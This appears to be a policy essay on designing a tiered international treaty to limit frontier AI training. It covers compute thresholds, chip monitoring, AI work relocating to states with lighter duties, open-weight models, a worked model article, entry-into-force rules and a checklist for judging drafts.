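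One objection to providing chips is that those that run a model can also train one. At the 2025 price of about $31,000, the UN's $3 billion would buy some 96,000 H100s, or about 670 for each of 144 countries. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 670 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six weeks. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Remote access also carries risks, because a strong model can help a user attack computer networks without the weights leaving the data centre, and developers can train a rival on the model's answers.

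Remote access may also fail as an inducement, because a provider that can close a customer's account has power over that customer. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as Dunya News reported.

The first answer seems right for most of what poorer states need now, and the second for large stocks of chips. A treaty can still offer some local hardware. If the UN fund spent a tenth of its money on chips, each of the 144 countries could have about 67 H100s. A forbidden training run on that many chips would take more than a year, so lighter inspections, twice a year, would be enough. Larger regional centres could serve several countries under continuous monitoring.

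Belfield describes chips that could widen this offer. Some would exchange data too slowly for their owner to link them into a large training cluster, although developers have learned to train smaller models over slow connections. Others would work only while they kept receiving a signed electronic certificate. Those chips would be harder to misuse, but whoever issued the certificates could also switch off a hospital's computers during a trade dispute. Recipients would have good reason to refuse them if the United States alone issued the certificates, but might accept them if the treaty body did so and could withhold certificates only after a vote in which both tiers took part.

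## Stopping AI work from moving to states with lighter duties

If a duty applies in one state and not in another, a developer can avoid it by moving the work, and any danger moves too. The incentive to move depends on which duties differ. The cost of a monitoring post would hardly drive away the owner of 10,000 H100s worth $310 million. A slow approval process would cost more, because leaving those chips idle for three months wastes about $15.5 million (310 ÷ 20) if they last five years, before any lost sales. A ban that applied only in the upper tier would create the strongest incentive, because moving would be the only lawful way to do the work.

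A treaty that applies its ban, security rules and pre-release tests to every party removes most of the incentive to move AI work elsewhere. Developers could still gain by moving to states outside the treaty, to parties that enforce the common duties badly, or to parties with lighter versions of the duties that vary, such as continuous monitoring.

### Three ways to move

Developers can build data centres abroad, rent computing power there remotely, or move the company's legal seat.

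| Route | What moves | What a treaty body would see | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building abroad | Chips, money and some staff | Chip orders, permits, construction, a new grid connection | Who will use the site |
| Renting remotely | Data and software | Very little, unless the data centre's operator reports its customers | Who the customer is and whether it is training a model |
| Moving the legal seat | Registration documents | A new entry in a company register | Who really controls the company |

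Building data centers is slow and hard to hide. Renting chips is much faster, but it leaves every chip where it was, so it changes a state's tier only if the treaty counts chips by use rather than location. If a company moves only its legal seat, the same staff could train the same model in the same building, but a different state might be responsible for the company.

### What factories and ships did

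Climate policy provides the best evidence on whether companies move to avoid regulation. Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and many factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, while competitors elsewhere often pay nothing. Economists call any resulting rise in emissions outside the regulated area carbon leakage, and usually express it as a share of the cut in emissions inside.

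Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of emissions trading. In the 25 forecasting studies that gave comparable figures, average leakage was 27 per cent, meaning that for every 100 tonnes cut, 27 would reappear elsewhere. The estimates ranged from minus 8 to 90 per cent. Studies of what actually happened found much less leakage, and when Chen and colleagues pooled them, they found no significant effect on trade in goods or on emissions that firms shifted between their own sites. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, also found no evidence of leakage.

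Existing factories mostly stayed where they were, but companies built some new ones elsewhere. The four studies that Chen and colleagues pooled found a significant shift in new investment towards unregulated places, and the effect was stronger in industries that can move easily. In China's regional trial schemes, investment moved even though permits averaged only about $5 a tonne.

Electricity is the closest parallel to rented computing power, because the buyer can stay in place and receive the supply over a wire. When some north-eastern American states capped emissions from their power stations, plants just outside the area generated more electricity. The pooled increase was small for coal, and larger but very uncertain for other fuels.

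These results probably understate the risk for AI. Most of the European studies cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free, so staying cost them little. A treaty cannot similarly exempt AI developers from a ban on dangerous training.

Shipowners can easily register their ships outside the country where they run their business. Greek owners control 5,124 ships, but only 562 fly the Greek flag, To Vima reports. Many of the others use open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships and require little connection with the country. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up 45 per cent of the world's shipping capacity at the start of 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). None of the three was among the largest shipowning countries, which in 2026 were still Greece, China and Japan (UNCTAD's *Maritime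 and other transport* (2026)).

Offshore Energy reports that ships registered in Liberia, Malta and the Marshall Islands now do well in port inspections, so an open register need not be lax. The worse problem is a "shadow fleet" of mostly older tankers, often with unclear ownership and no insurance, used to evade sanctions. UNCTAD cites a finding that the average time between a ship coming under sanctions and changing its flag halved in 2025. Something similar might happen under an AI treaty, with most developers settling in respectable jurisdictions and a few moving on each time a state tightened its rules.

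### Where AI differs

A large data centre cannot switch jurisdictions as a ship can by changing its flag. The 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $1 billion at the 2025 price, and few states with light duties could quickly supply the power. A 10²⁴ FLOP run of the same length would need only 325 H100s. They would cost about $10 million, and many more countries could host them.

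Because few states supply advanced chips, they could also help enforce the treaty. A cement company that wants to leave Europe can buy its machinery from many countries, but an AI developer depends on those few states for chips. They could refuse to supply chips to a site in a state that broke the rules, though they could do nothing about chips already there.

Rapid growth in computing power, however, could speed the move of AI work to states with lighter duties. If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, capacity added from now on will make up 60 per cent of the stock in one year and 84 per cent in two. If states with lighter duties have no AI chips today but attract a quarter of all new capacity, they would have 21 per cent of the world total in two years (0.25 × 0.84). Cement works last for decades, so a similar shift in that industry would take far longer to matter.

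A mass departure of existing AI work therefore seems unlikely. But new data centres may well be built increasingly in states with lighter duties, and developers could easily rent computing power abroad. If heavy duties depended only on where a company has its legal seat, some companies would almost certainly move it.

Wide membership reduces all of this. In the forecasts that Chen and colleagues compared, leakage fell by almost five percentage points for each additional ten percentage points of world emissions covered by a scheme. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness was 28 per cent if the EU acted without China and 3 per cent if China joined. An AI treaty that included both the United States and China would cover most of the world's computing power from the start.

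### Duties that follow the developer

Most treaty duties apply to what happens on a state's territory, but a treaty can also require a state to regulate its own people abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its criminal law to its citizens wherever they are, so a chemist cannot escape the ban by working in a country that never joined. An AI treaty could likewise require states to punish their own developers for forbidden training runs anywhere in the world, even if the host state did nothing.

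A treaty has to define a developer's home state so that moving its legal seat abroad is not enough to change it. American tax law has had a similar rule since 2004. When a company moves its seat abroad, the United States still taxes it as American if its former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new parent and it does little real business in the new country. A treaty could similarly make a developer the responsibility of every party where it is registered or where its senior managers or controlling owners are based. More than one state might then be responsible for the same developer, which is inconvenient but safer than having no state responsible.

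Because developers can rent chips remotely, a treaty needs to place a duty on the chips' owners. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states license large models, the firms that train them, and data-centre operators with more than, for example, 1,000 chips. Licensed operators could not rent to unlicensed firms and would have to report customers training frontier models. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the rule would cover most of the chips a developer could rent if the United States applied it to those companies' sites at home and abroad.

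A home state can fine its own company, but it cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host's permission. The host's privacy law may also forbid the operator from naming its customers. The treaty would need to oblige hosts to admit inspectors and to let operators report who their customers are. Trager and colleagues warn that states would probably object if a leading power monitored firms in other countries itself.

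### One standard for every ship in port

Shipping treaties deal with states that register ships under lenient rules by regulating the ships when they arrive in port. Under the main convention on pollution from ships, a party must give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than those from parties. If a tanker registered in a non-party state enters a party's port, inspectors check it against the same rules as any other tanker and can hold it there until the owner repairs it. Registering the tanker in a non-party state therefore doesn't let the owner save money on safety on that route.

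The inspections also put pressure on the registers, because the regional inspection bodies rank flags by their ships' records. Panama is on the middling "grey list" of the body covering Europe and the North Atlantic, according to Lloyd's List. Panama's authorities found that cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old accounted for over 70 per cent of detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, and responded with age limits.

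For AI, the equivalent of a port is the market where a model is sold. The EU AI Act already covers developers outside the EU that offer a model in the EU. A treaty could require any model sold in a party's territory to pass the same tests, wherever its developer trained it. Moving to a state with lighter testing rules would then help only developers willing to give up customers in the states that joined the treaty.

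Inspecting foreign models when they enter a country's market, as ports inspect foreign ships, misses models that developers keep for their own staff and models that armies use. Inspectors also cannot tell from a finished model how much computation went into it. Parties can therefore use these inspections to enforce testing duties, but not a ban on large training runs.

### Trade bans and certified states

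The Montreal Protocol went further by restricting trade with states that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990. The original 1987 version, also published by UNEP, prohibited developing-country parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties from 1993 and provided for a later ban on importing listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The measures were meant to bring more states in and to stop producers from moving to those outside. Brack, who studied the protocol's trade measures, notes that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Every UN member has since joined, so there are no non-parties left for the ban to apply to.

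Two details of the Montreal Protocol are worth copying. Its ban on trade with non-parties exempted any that submitted data and were found by the parties to comply with the controls, so it penalised failing to follow the controls more than staying outside the treaty. The protocol also gave developing countries a ten-year delay "to meet [their] basic domestic needs", not to help them become exporters. An AI treaty could similarly reserve lighter duties for computing power that a state's own residents use. A foreign developer that rented or built computing power there would keep the heavier duties of its home state. This matters because a ban on trade with non-parties does not stop work from moving to a party in a lower tier.

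Trager and colleagues propose adding certification to the trade approach. A new international organisation would certify states, rather than individual companies, by checking whether their laws met a common standard and whether their regulators could enforce it. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. Civil aviation works similarly. If a country's regulator falls short of the international standard, the United States can prohibit that country's airlines from flying to the US.

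A state could lose its own certificate if it did not impose these restrictions on others. Sanctions usually fail because each government would rather leave the cost to somebody else. Under this rule, trade with uncertified states would stop by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would take more political will to launch and could collapse if one major market left. Small states that lack a regulator could still join, because the organisation could monitor companies on their behalf.

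Import limits would be the hardest part to enforce, because a car whose engineers used an uncertified model looks like any other car. The parties to the ozone treaty faced the same difficulty with goods made using the controlled chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. AI negotiators would do better to restrict models, online AI services and chips rather than ordinary goods. Trager and colleagues think world trade law probably permits this on safety or security grounds, provided that the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily. If the treaty has tiers, a certificate should also confirm that the state applies the common duties to foreign developers. Otherwise a lower-tier state could keep its certificate and still attract the work that the treaty was meant to control.

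### Published weights reach every tier at once

None of these remedies works on a model whose developer has published its weights. Anyone can download such a model, run it and train it further, so its abilities are available to states in every tier from the day of release. Users still need chips, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

The gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones is now short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which trailed the first closed model at its level by 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

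Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the actual lag behind the frontier longer.

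Even at eight months, tiers based on compute would miss a lot of capability. They identify the states where somebody could train a leading model, but a group in any state with enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly the capabilities that the best public models had at the start of September. A state can gain that ability in less time than it would take to notify it of new duties under most graduation rules.

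The problem extends to further training, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits to 10²³ FLOP. A state with 79 H100s, few enough to qualify for lighter inspections, could reach that limit in about five weeks. Inspectors who came twice a year would discover a breach only afterwards. If the treaty body could read the sealed usage records remotely every week or two, it could step in before the run finished, without more visits.

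The same draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but some published models already exceed that threshold, and the ban would not affect them. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

One of the common duties is a rule against publishing dangerous weights. Raschka's figures suggest that this rule would gain little time if it bound only American developers, because a Chinese company might publish an equally capable model about three months later. China would therefore have to accept the rule too, and its developers have commercial reasons to resist. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights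 would let other organisations run the model on their own chips, so a treaty that limited a developer's chips would give it more reason to publish.

A ban on all open-weight models would be a bad deal for states in the lower tiers, because no foreign provider can switch these models off. A narrower rule would let developers publish any model unless tests showed that it could help cause a catastrophe. Testers would also have to test the model after further training, which can add abilities it lacked on release.

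## A worked draft of a tier article

The model article below is only an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. Its numbers suit the hypothetical world of states A to G, which have 30 million H100-equivalents in total. Real negotiators would start far apart. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a figure for a training ban. Those figures range from 10²⁴ FLOP, which the model article uses, to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much.

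A "covered model" is one trained with more compute than a second, lower threshold, here 10²³ FLOP. The Technical Body is the treaty's permanent staff, and the Council is a committee with elected members from both tiers.

### The model article

> 1. Each Party shall prevent any training run above the ban threshold, whether on its territory or by its own developers anywhere. It shall ensure that developers guard the weights of covered models and test each covered model before anyone, including their own staff, uses it. It shall prohibit the publication of weights that tests have shown to be dangerous. It shall warn all Parties within six hours of learning that a covered model has escaped its developer's control.

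These duties have no tiers, because one breach anywhere could harm every state.

> 2. Annex A sets the ban threshold and the testing threshold. Each year, both fall to one third of their previous value, unless the Council adopts another rate based on evidence from the Technical Body. Operations are counted as performed or as half-precision equivalents, whichever total is higher.

The thresholds keep falling even if the Council is deadlocked. The counting rule, from Scher and colleagues, stops developers from lowering their total by switching number formats.

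> 3. A Party qualifies for the upper tier if it has at least 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Annex B lists the Parties that qualify on the date of adoption. The Parties shall review the H100-equivalent threshold every year.

Parliaments can see from the list which states start in the upper tier. The fixed number also applies to a state that is building but whose share stays flat only because everyone else is building too.

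> 4. A Party's computing power consists of the AI chips on its territory, plus those planned for sites that will open within two years and already have a permit, a grid connection and construction under way. Each Party shall report both. The Technical Body shall publish every Party's share once a year and keep the chips' locations confidential.

Location is the easiest basis to check from outside, and counting unfinished sites gives governments time to prepare.

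> 5. A Party that qualifies at two successive yearly counts enters the upper tier one year after the second count, unless three-quarters of the other Parties vote within 60 days to block its entry. It leaves the tier once two successive counts show its share below 3 per cent and its stock below 900,000 H100-equivalents.

Moving up is automatic because a state facing heavier duties has every reason to lobby against them.

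> 6. (a) A Party whose installed and ordered chips could complete a run at the ban threshold within a year shall accept continuous monitoring and report every 90 days. (b) Any other Party shall accept two visits and submit one report each year. (c) An upper-tier Party shall also give inspectors its data centres' rental records. (d) Every Party shall admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it. The inspected Party has no vote.

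The frequency of routine inspections depends on how quickly a state could break the ban, but inspectors can demand to see a suspicious site in any state.

> 7. Each upper-tier Party shall run a testing institute that also serves other Parties, and shall pay a yearly contribution in proportion to its share. The contributions pay for inspections and for the support that Annex C promises to Parties outside the upper tier. A Party one year behind on its contribution loses its vote until it pays. A recipient whose support is late may postpone its duty to collect statistics on minor incidents, but may not postpone any duty in paragraph 1 or 6.

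A late payment should cost the state that owes the money, without giving anyone permission to do something dangerous.

> 8. If a Party has not reported within 60 days of the due date, the Technical Body shall estimate its computing power, and the Party shall have upper-tier duties until inspectors confirm its figures. A Party without the staff to count its chips may ask the Technical Body to count them.

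Without a default tier, a state close to the threshold could avoid the heavier duties by sending nothing.

### Which states must ratify first

The drafters still have to decide which states must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. The published drafts offer little help. The 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. F and G, with 4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could therefore start a ban that was meant to be global but did not bind A or B. None of the 15 articles in Scher and colleagues' draft covers entry into force.

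The 1996 test ban treaty has the opposite problem. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified, but the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, so states can also withdraw their ratification during a long wait.

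The drafters chose the 44 states because they had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations, whether or not they wanted the treaty. India blocked consensus at the Geneva talks and then voted against the text at the UN General Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty cannot take effect without India. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an account by an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, lists the 44-state rule among the points already in dispute that summer.

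The parties cannot easily correct the mistake. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) reproduces the treaty text, which lets states propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force, so they cannot use an amendment to shorten the list that is delaying it. The states that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the condition. A joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expresses regret over "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states whose ratification is still missing.

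The test ban treaty has still done some good. Its organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, and most of the world has observed an informal ban on testing, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* points out. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. An AI treaty that was not yet in force would be worse off, because training runs are much harder to detect from a distance than nuclear tests.

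To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised states that accounted for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Because the rule named no state, the protocol could survive the refusal of the United States (36 per cent of those emissions) and Australia (2 per cent). But nearly every other developed country then had to join, as the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol* notes. With those two out, Russia, at 17 per cent, could block the protocol alone. It ratified in November 2004, after the EU backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

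Applied to states A to G, the rules give very different results.

| Condition for entry into force | Smallest group that meets it | States that can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any two states | Two states with no AI chips | None |
| All of A to E | A, B, C, D and E | A, B, C, D and E |
| 70 per cent of world compute | A and B (73 per cent) | A |
| 85 per cent of world compute | A, B, C and either D or E | A and B |

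If A to E must all ratify, each has a veto, so E could hold out for concessions although it has only 5 per cent of the computing power. Under the 70 per cent rule, A and B are enough, and the treaty cannot take effect without A because all the other states together have only 45 per cent. But A, C, D and E have 74 per cent, so the treaty could take effect without B. A would probably refuse to ratify if B, its closest rival, might stay out. Under an 85 per cent rule, A and B must both join, since all the states other than B have only 82 per cent together, and no other state can block the treaty alone.

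Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold would be too low here, because A has 55 of the upper tier's 92 percentage points, or about 60 per cent of that group's computing power, and would meet the condition by itself. An AI treaty should also fix the shares on the day of adoption. Otherwise, A could meet even the 70 per cent rule alone by doubling its computing power before ratifying. If nobody else added any, it would have 110 of 155 units, or 71 per cent. Kyoto avoided this problem by using 1990 emissions.

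If everyone already knows which two states are indispensable, it is simpler to name them.

> 9. This Treaty enters into force 90 days after 30 states have ratified it, including A and B. If this has not happened within three years of adoption, the states that have ratified may bring it into force among themselves by a two-thirds vote. No Party may make a reservation to this Article.

Only the two states whose absence would defeat the training ban can delay the treaty, and they cannot delay it forever. If A stayed out, the others might still want the incident warnings, the chip registers and the support fund, but would probably want to suspend the training ban until A joined. The article's last sentence guards against reservations, which are statements by which a state excludes a duty as it joins. Without that sentence, an upper-tier state might ratify the treaty and try to opt out of the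 upper tier on the same day.

States will also ask how quickly they can leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a state outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to catch up with the leading parties and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. Under the 12 months' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft, the parties could still be bound long after the newcomer had started training. But a short notice period could also let A leave and race ahead. Four months seems acceptable if inspectors stay until the last day, because the other parties would then at least see what A was preparing.

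### Four difficult cases

Suppose a company from A builds a campus with 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power in H, a small state with almost no chips of its own. Under paragraph 4, all of that computing power counts towards H. Inspections work well at first, because continuous monitoring starts when the company orders the chips. But once H enters the upper tier, it has to run a testing institute and loses its support. If contributions are $40 million for each percentage point, H also owes $240 million a year for chips it neither owns nor uses, while A owes nothing for them.

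The remedy is to split the duties. H should admit the inspectors, the owner's home state should pay the contribution, and the developer's home state should test the models. Paragraph 6(c), on rental records, should also change. H does not have to hand over the records until it enters the upper tier, at least a year after the second count, and a campus that takes four months to build could be running long before then. The duty to hand them over should apply to any large site from its first day, whatever its host's tier.

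The default tier in paragraph 8 fails if A withholds its figures, because it imposes the duties of the upper tier, which A already has. Withholding them also affects other states, because nobody can calculate a state's share without the world total. If the Technical Body left A out, the total would fall from 100 units to 45, and F's 3 units would rise from 3 to 6.7 per cent of the total, enough to put F in the upper tier.

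An estimate is better but still uncertain. Suppose the Technical Body can only place A between 45 and 75 units, and F has grown to 4.8. F would have 5.2 per cent of the world total on the low estimate and 3.9 per cent on the high one. Under the article, a state should therefore move up on an estimated total only if it would qualify at both ends of the range.

A also needs a reason to report. The treaty could base A's contribution on the high estimate. In the original example that is 75 of 120 units, or 62.5 per cent instead of 55, which would cost A an extra $300 million a year. The Council could also suspend A's vote, much as the test ban treaty lets its conference suspend a state's rights. Sixty days is too long to wait when a dangerous run may be under way. Scher and colleagues would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to answer it.

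None of this would force A to comply if it were determined to refuse. Finke assumes that, unless the parties can shut down each other's chips, great powers will comply mainly to protect their reputations. If A still refused, the other parties' last resort would be to leave the treaty.

In the next case, a developer reaches frontier ability with 8 × 10²² FLOP, just below the testing threshold. Its model is not a covered model, so nobody has to test it. Because paragraph 1 prohibits publishing weights only if tests have shown them to be dangerous, the developer can lawfully release a model that anyone could misuse.

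To close this gap, the definition of a covered model should include any model that matches an agreed reference model on a short set of tests, however little compute went into it. Developers would have to run those tests before using or publishing any general-purpose model above, say, 10²¹ FLOP. The Technical Body also needs to act quickly when it finds such a model. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The body can also test models trained with too little compute to be banned, to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve.

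If an emergency cut lowered the ban threshold to a third of its previous level, a state whose only AI chips were a university's 64 H100s would need continuous monitoring without having bought any more. The common budget should pay for that monitoring. A dishonest developer could still skip the tests or hide the results, so detecting violations would depend heavily on its staff. Scher and colleagues would void confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to employees who report them.

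Finally, suppose the treaty promised F $90 million to train officials and set up a testing institute, but only $30 million has arrived when F enters the upper tier with 6 per cent of the world's computing power. Paragraph 5 moves F up regardless, which is right for monitoring. But Annex C limits support to states outside the upper tier, so F loses its claim to the remaining $60 million on the day it has to open the institute. F also owes $240 million to the fund that failed to pay it in full.

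F should keep its claim to the missing $60 million after it moves. The treaty could deduct that amount from F's first contribution, leaving $180 million, and the donor that failed to pay would still owe the fund its share. F could wait until a year after it received the full amount to open its institute, and another state's institute would test its models until then. The overdue amount should be calculated from the fund's accounts, because F might never call its support adequate if it could decide for itself.

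### A checklist for judging any draft

- Does every duty whose breach could harm all states bind all parties, with no exemptions or delays?
- Can a government work out its tier from the text and published figures before it signs?
- If a data centre's host, owner and user are in three states, which of them must admit inspectors, which must pay and which must test the models?
- How much could a fast-growing state build, and what could it train, before the heavier duties began?
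- Can any state veto its own move to a higher tier, or an inspection on its own territory?
- Is withholding figures always more expensive than reporting them, even for a state already in the upper tier?
- What would bring a dangerous model to the inspectors' attention if its training compute were below every threshold?
- Who can change a threshold, how quickly, and do the states that the change affects have a vote?
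- Does each promise of support name a payer, an amount, a date and a consequence for not paying?
- Could late support excuse a breach that endangers other states?
- Which states can stop the treaty from entering into force, and can the others change that condition if they are still waiting years later?
- Could the treaty bind one leading AI state and leave its main rival free?
- Is the notice period for withdrawal longer than the time it takes to build a frontier data centre, and do inspections continue until it ends?
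- If a government wanted to sign the treaty and escape its heavier duties, which clause would it use?
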